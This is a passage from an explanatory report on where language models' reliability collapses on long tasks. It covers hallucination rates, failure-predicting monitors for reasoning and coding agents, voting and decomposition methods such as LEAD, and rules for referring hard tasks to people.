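The clearest current figures are for factual questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports results on the firm's AA-Omniscience benchmark, which lets models decline to answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. In late October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

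A model can answer more questions correctly and still give wrong answers more often. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% rate means it got about 5% wrong and declined 37%. Both Gemini models' scores match the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. If the same formula produced Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48, it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. About one in five of the answers it gave would then be wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

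A low rate isn't a sign of ability either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

These figures are only a partial guide to multi-step tasks. A factual question has a single gap that the model might detect, but in a long task, high confidence may be justified at every step even when the model is likely to fail overall. A solver that gets 99.9% of its Tower of Hanoi moves right completes only 13% of 11-disk puzzles, which take 2,047 moves. To decline when it should, it would have to estimate its chance of getting every move right, which is a different skill from recognising a missing fact.

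### Warning signs in written reasoning

A separate program could watch the model's reasoning for signs of failure. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (August 2026) tested this with five small open models deciding whether logical formulas had a solution. For each model, the researchers chose the difficulty levels at which it succeeded 30% to 90% of the time, because easier levels gave too few failures to study and harder ones too few successes. They describe this range as an ad hoc rule for their study.

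A program labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its function, such as proposing values, checking them or rejecting an earlier assumption. The researchers then compared 105 wrong answers by Llama3-8B with right answers by Qwen3-14B to the same problems. The wrong answers averaged 40 sentences and the right ones 60. In the wrong answers, a larger share of the sentences were checks, there was more repetition, and the final answer began 77% of the way through the text instead of 90%. The wrong answers covered about as much of the formula as the right ones, so skipping parts of it doesn't explain the errors.

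Some of these differences reflect how the two models write. A deployed monitor watches one model, so it is more relevant to compare that model's right answers with its wrong ones. Most of the differences shrank or reversed in that comparison. The most consistent sign of a wrong answer was a higher share of sentences that rejected an earlier assumption. In an answer of about 40 sentences, Llama3-8B wrote about 1.6 such sentences when it was wrong and 0.8 when it was right. This difference is too small to identify a single wrong answer with much confidence.

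A detector that combined several features flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers before the model stated them, typically 23 sentences ahead. It flagged 78.2% for OLMo2-13B but only 35.7% for the larger Llama3-70B, typically with no warning time. The detector's practical value is unclear because the paper doesn't report how often it flagged right answers, and a detector that flagged everything would catch every error.

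When a formula had no solution, the detector was close to useless before the final answer. Given one wrong and one right piece of reasoning, it would have ranked the wrong one as riskier only 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method also needs examples of success to compare failures against. At levels where a model nearly always fails, its failures look like its normal behaviour. The detector may therefore help at levels where the success rate is falling, but it is least suited to the levels after the drop.

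The researchers also tried to repair errors with new prompts. On formulas without a solution, Llama3-70B was right only 13.3% of the time. Asking it to try again carefully gave 10%, while telling it to split the problem into cases and search for contradictions gave 85%. The model's limit therefore depended partly on the method it used. However, the successful prompt also included a warning that the formula might have no solution, and none of the formulas in the test had one. The same prompt might make the model wrongly reject formulas that do have a solution.

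### Signs of trouble in coding agents

Coding agents leave longer records, with commands, error messages and test results. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which failed runs were longer, varied more and accumulated more errors. Its system predicts failure from the first part of a run and restarts runs that look unpromising. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), this cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of successful runs. Another system ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time on a customer-service benchmark and 80% of the time on software tasks, but it analyzed complete runs, which is too late to prevent failure.

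The value of an alarm depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, it raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If 500 runs fail, it raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones. The monitor can therefore be more useful once the agent has passed its limit, when most alarms are correct. Restarting the agent after a false alarm can also disrupt a run that would have succeeded.

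A monitor may also score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure* therefore asks how well monitors can tell successful runs from failed ones when the model and task are the same. The answer affects what the system should do after an alarm. If a model has a 50% chance of success, a second independent attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 75%. If the chance is 1%, as it may be past a cliff, a second attempt raises it only to about 2%. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that monitors should predict the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself, so that the system can restart after a bad run but pass a task beyond the model's limit to a stronger model or a person.

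### A million moves without an error

Splitting a task into small steps can raise the limit considerably. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

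The system collected answers to each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is the worst case, because errors that differ from one another split the wrong votes. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, close to what the researchers measured, voting changes the outcome completely:

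| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | About zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Voting is practical because each call makes only one move. If each call had to make 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely right, so the system would need a huge number of answers for the right one to win the vote.

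The system also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Length was therefore a useful warning sign, and the system lost only one move when it discarded an answer. In the logic problems, however, Llama3-8B's wrong answers were shorter than Qwen3-14B's right ones, so a monitor needs calibrating for each model and task.

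The solution took more than three million calls to the model, for a puzzle that a short program solves almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test reliable execution, and they supplied the strategy. The result shows that a collapse caused by small, independent errors is avoidable when someone can divide the task into steps in advance, but not that a model can find the right division itself.

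### When the model keeps making the same mistake

Voting fails if a model is usually wrong at a step, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and a 2% chance when it is ten.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in the checkers puzzle. They gave the models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most steps had almost no errors, but on puzzles with 12 or more checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. It mostly chose the right move but then described the new board incorrectly, often leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

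A single missing checker ruins the whole attempt, because the next call has no earlier record to compare with the board it receives. It can make a good move on that board, but the puzzle has already changed. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes such mistakes less likely, and errors stayed rare at every step.

Their method, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context when a step looks doubtful:

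1. The system asks for the next move several times, usually once for each checker of one colour. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the system asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves it has already accepted.
4. The remaining sequences vote on the current move until one option leads by three.

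Starting earlier helps because a step can be harder at the start of an answer than in the middle. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Single steps | Single steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
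| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Combining sequences with different starting points was the most important part of the method. Without it, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour.

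LEAD doesn't remove the problem of false agreement. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's initial answers were so often identical and wrong that LEAD would almost never have succeeded with its normal settings. The researchers raised the number of initial answers to 70 for that size, which made them more likely to disagree and trigger the longer check. The 80% success rate therefore depends on an adjustment that someone deploying the system would have to know to make.

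The extra reliability takes many more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens for single steps, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD, which is roughly 36,000 per move. GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million tokens with 17 of each colour. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so higher settings or newer models might not need the method on these puzzles.

The results also cast doubt on the idea of a single limit. With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate was 20%, 100%, 0%, 96% and then 0% as the puzzle grew by one checker of each colour at a time. An evaluator who tested only sizes 14 and 16 would have judged the model reliable in that range and missed the total failure between them.

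### Programs and conventional solvers

A model that writes a program to solve a puzzle doesn't have to carry out every step itself. In Lawsen's test, several 2025 models wrote programs for the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé take this as a sign that the models understood the method but failed to carry it out. A tester can check such a program's results on small puzzles before relying on it for large ones. Its accuracy shouldn't decline on the large puzzles unless it runs out of time or memory.

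This approach requires a secure place to run the code and a task with rules exact enough to program. It doesn't work for tasks that need a judgement about meaning at every step, as the harness experiments with the Qwen3 model showed.

For some tasks, a good general program already exists. *The Tell-Tale Trace* used a conventional solver to find the right answer to every formula, including those the models got wrong. But Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests showed that a solver doesn't always have a higher limit than a model. The planners' advantage in those tests was that the surrounding software can easily detect when a planner returns no plan.

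The planning tasks were already in a notation the planners could read. When a request arrives in ordinary language, a model has to translate it first, and a solver can correctly solve a mistranslated problem. Using a solver therefore moves part of the risk to the translation, which needs its own tests on longer and more complicated requests.

### Turning a measured limit into a rule of use

The simplest rule is to keep the system away from tasks it is likely to fail. The margin to leave below the collapse point depends on how much a failure costs compared with referring the task to a person. If an undetected failure costs 100 times as much as a referral, referral is cheaper on average whenever the chance of failure is above 1%.

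The table applies this to two logistic curves with a collapse point at level 700, assuming that the person always succeeds. One is the steep curve from the earlier worked example, and the other is ten times as wide.

| Cost of a failure compared with a referral | Refer when the chance of failure exceeds | Highest level for the steep curve | Highest level for the gentle curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 678 | 480 |
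| 100 times | 1% | 655 | 240 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 632 | 9 |

A sudden collapse at a known level is easier to manage than a gradual decline. Lowering the limit enough to make failures a hundred times rarer removes 46 levels from the steep model's range, but almost all of the gentle model's range. In practice, the limit should be lower than the table suggests, like the tested level of 600 in the worked example, although people will then receive some tasks the model would have solved.

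The margin must also allow for measurement error, such as the differences between Dai and Fan's repeated scans of the same model. No modest margin would cover the effect of changing the separator in their counting test, so the system should also reject or convert inputs in formats the evaluator didn't test. These measurements support having a margin but don't show how well any particular margin works in use.

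To enforce the limit, the system has to measure the difficulty of each request before the model starts. Counting the items on an invoice takes almost no computation. But finding the lookahead of a graph problem requires running the search that would solve it, so the system could just return that search's answer. In programming or research, the difficulty may become clear only during the work. A monitor that mainly recognises hard tasks is still useful there, because it can trigger a referral even if it can't distinguish a good run from a bad one.

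The check doesn't have to be perfect. If 3% of requests are above the limit and the check misses a tenth of them, 0.3% of all requests reach the model when they shouldn't. People must handle at least the full 3%, or 30 requests in every 1,000, plus any false alarms.

Referring a hard task to a person works best before the model answers, since a reviewer can easily miss a plausible error, such as a count that is too low by exactly 100. Referral reduces the risk only if the person can do the task.

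The measured limit applies to one model with one set of tools. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the same model completes longer tasks when it runs inside better software. Other software changes could make its performance worse. The tendency to guess can also change from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model's overall score on the firm's index was five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The firm revised the questions in October, which changed GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 51% to 50%.

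In the worked example, a full retest after every change would take about 800 runs. A smaller routine check is to run 20 new tasks at the old collapse point, where about ten should succeed. If the collapse point has dropped by 30 levels, only about one will succeed. The operator can then stop using the system near its limit until a full retest is complete.
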